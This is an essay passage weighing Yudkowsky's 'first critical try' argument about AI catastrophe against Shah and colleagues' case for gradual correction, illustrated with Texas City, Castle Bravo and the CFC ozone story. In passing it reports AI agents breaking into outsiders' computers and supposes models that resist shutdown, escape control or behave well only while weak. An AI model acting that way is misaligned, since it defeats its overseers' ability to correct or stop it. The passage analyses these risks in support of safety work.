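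Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more specific version of this argument about AI in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He argues that developers have to get alignment right "on the first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He believes ordinary science and engineering could solve every difficulty he describes if researchers had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

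Yudkowsky's example of what time and retries can provide is the function that determines how strongly each unit in a neural network responds to its input. For decades most networks used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. A much simpler function, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, works far better, but researchers took decades to discover it, confirm that it worked and adopt it widely. Alignment may have equally simple solutions, but he expects developers to face the critical try before they find them.

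The argument rests on four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe from which nobody could recover.
2. Some system will be the first with this ability, and nobody can observe beforehand what it does once it has it.
3. Weaker systems are a poor guide to how that system will behave.
4. People rarely make something this complicated work without failing first.

Ordinary mistakes seem unlikely to make the first premise true. Shah and colleagues argue that there are few settings in which a handful of actions could severely harm humanity without anyone intending it. Systems that have to withstand deliberate attacks should also withstand accidents, and governments can keep AI out of the most extreme situations, such as decisions about using nuclear weapons. Shah and colleagues see two main exceptions: military competition might lead governments to use AI despite the danger,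 and an AI doing scientific research might invent something terrible without realising it. They give the example of mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, whose dangers scientists have already described.

But their reassurance applies only to mistakes. They consider severe harm much more likely to come from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, or from misalignment, in which the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. For most risks, they favour an approach they call "observe and mitigate", which is close to iterative deployment, but they reject it for severe harms. A hostile person or AI can take thousands of actions and choose the ones that defeat the defences, so the rarity of disastrous accidents is weak evidence that deliberate harm will be rare too.

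Nobody knows how likely an AI is to become hostile in this way. Shah and colleagues expect future models to become good at planning, and say developers very often reward behaviour they did not intend. They are much less certain that training will produce harmful long-term goals, and consider this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

Gradual progress would weaken the second premise. Shah and colleagues share OpenAI's view that developers can learn from a series of steadily stronger systems. They expect an AI's general abilities to grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. A model might suddenly improve at one task, but a plan to overpower humanity would require many abilities, and the weakest would limit the plan. Developers would probably see AI systems attempt dangerous things badly before any system could do them well.

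Even gradual progress gives developers only a limited number of attempts to correct failures. Suppose it takes three years to get from the first alarming failures to an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and developers need six months to understand a failure, fix it and check the fix. They would have time for six rounds of correction. If AI systems took over AI research and the same progress took three months, developers would not have time to complete one round.

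Shah and colleagues take this possibility seriously because they expect growth to be smooth relative to research effort, not calendar time. They also plan to use AI to speed up safety research. That may work for writing and running tests, but it cannot shorten the wait for a harm that takes 18 months to appear in people's lives.

If one large leap in capability had a 50% chance of ending in disaster, ten small steps with a 2% chance each would be much safer, but together they would still have an 18% chance of disaster. Gradual progress reduces the total risk to an acceptable level only if developers use what they learn at each step to make the next one safer.

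Smaller failures could provide those lessons, which is the best reply to the third premise. AI agents have already broken into outsiders' computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded with stricter isolation, closer monitoring and new tests. If the same fault might one day lead an AI to escape human control, responding to these incidents was useful practice for preventing that.

However, as with Weil's punitive damages, small failures help prevent a large one only if they share a cause with it. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. An inquiry led by James Baker, a former American secretary of state, found that BP had wrongly taken declining rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters. The explosion began when workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and measures that prevent falls,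 such as better handrails, do not prevent that mistake.

AI developers could make the same mistake. A company might eliminate rude answers and invented refund policies without learning whether its model would resist a shutdown. Training can also hide failures. A model that behaves well only because it is weak, like the clerk in Alexander's Hell, may stop behaving well just when it becomes dangerous.

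As for the fourth premise, people do sometimes get dangerous things right the first time. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and they calculated that it would not. Shah and colleagues cite this calculation as the kind of precaution that severe risks require.

American weapons designers were less successful with the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in March 1954. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. Physicists had a strong theory of nuclear reactions, yet they got one crucial calculation right and another badly wrong. Alignment researchers have no theory nearly as good, and Shah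 and colleagues describe their approach as a roadmap with many open problems.

Bostrom is right that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, but this does not make earlier experience useless. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends mainly on the third premise, on which the evidence so far is mixed. Developers have repaired some failures in ways that seem to last, but they could still switch off every AI they have repaired.

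### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

People once stopped nearly irreversible worldwide damage in time, though not because customers noticed a fault. In the late 1920s Thomas Midgley, who had already discovered leaded petrol, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. They replaced gases that could poison people or catch fire, and companies later used them in spray cans and foam. CFCs were a great success with customers, whose refrigerators kept food just as cold while the gas from millions of older ones escaped into the atmosphere.

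In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, using a detector he had invented. He thought that such small amounts could not be a hazard. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published a reason for concern. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down in the lower atmosphere, so the gases eventually rise to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which attack the ozone that shields the ground from the same light:

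Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy roughly 100,000 molecules of ozone. With less ozone, people would get more skin cancer. When Molina and Rowland published their prediction, nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs.

Customers did respond once scientists had told them about the danger. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1975 the manufacturer Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs. The American government banned them from most sprays in 1978. But companies found it harder to replace CFCs in refrigerators and industrial cleaning, and by the early 1980s world production was rising again.

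Forecasts had also become more reassuring. In 1984 the American National Research Council estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy only 2% to 4% of the world's ozone. The following year, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their research station at Halley Bay, measured in the Antarctic spring, had fallen by about 40% in roughly a decade. Software that processed readings from a NASA satellite had flagged similarly low values as probable errors.

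The forecasts had left out chemical reactions on the surface of icy polar clouds, which make chlorine much more destructive. British scientists still detected the ozone loss because they had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs.

In September 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's prediction, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Researchers were still flying through the ozone hole to collect the evidence that would confirm its cause. At first, the treaty only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew stronger, governments tightened the limits, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

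Nobody could remove the gases already in the air, some of which last for about a century. In 2022 a scientific assessment for the United Nations predicted that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Governments acted more than a decade after the first warning, but the damage built up slowly enough that they could still prevent most of it by ending production of the gases.

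Luck also limited the damage to the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed products similar to CFCs with bromine in place of chlorine. A bromine atom destroys up to about 100 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. Crutzen thought that the world would then have had an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.
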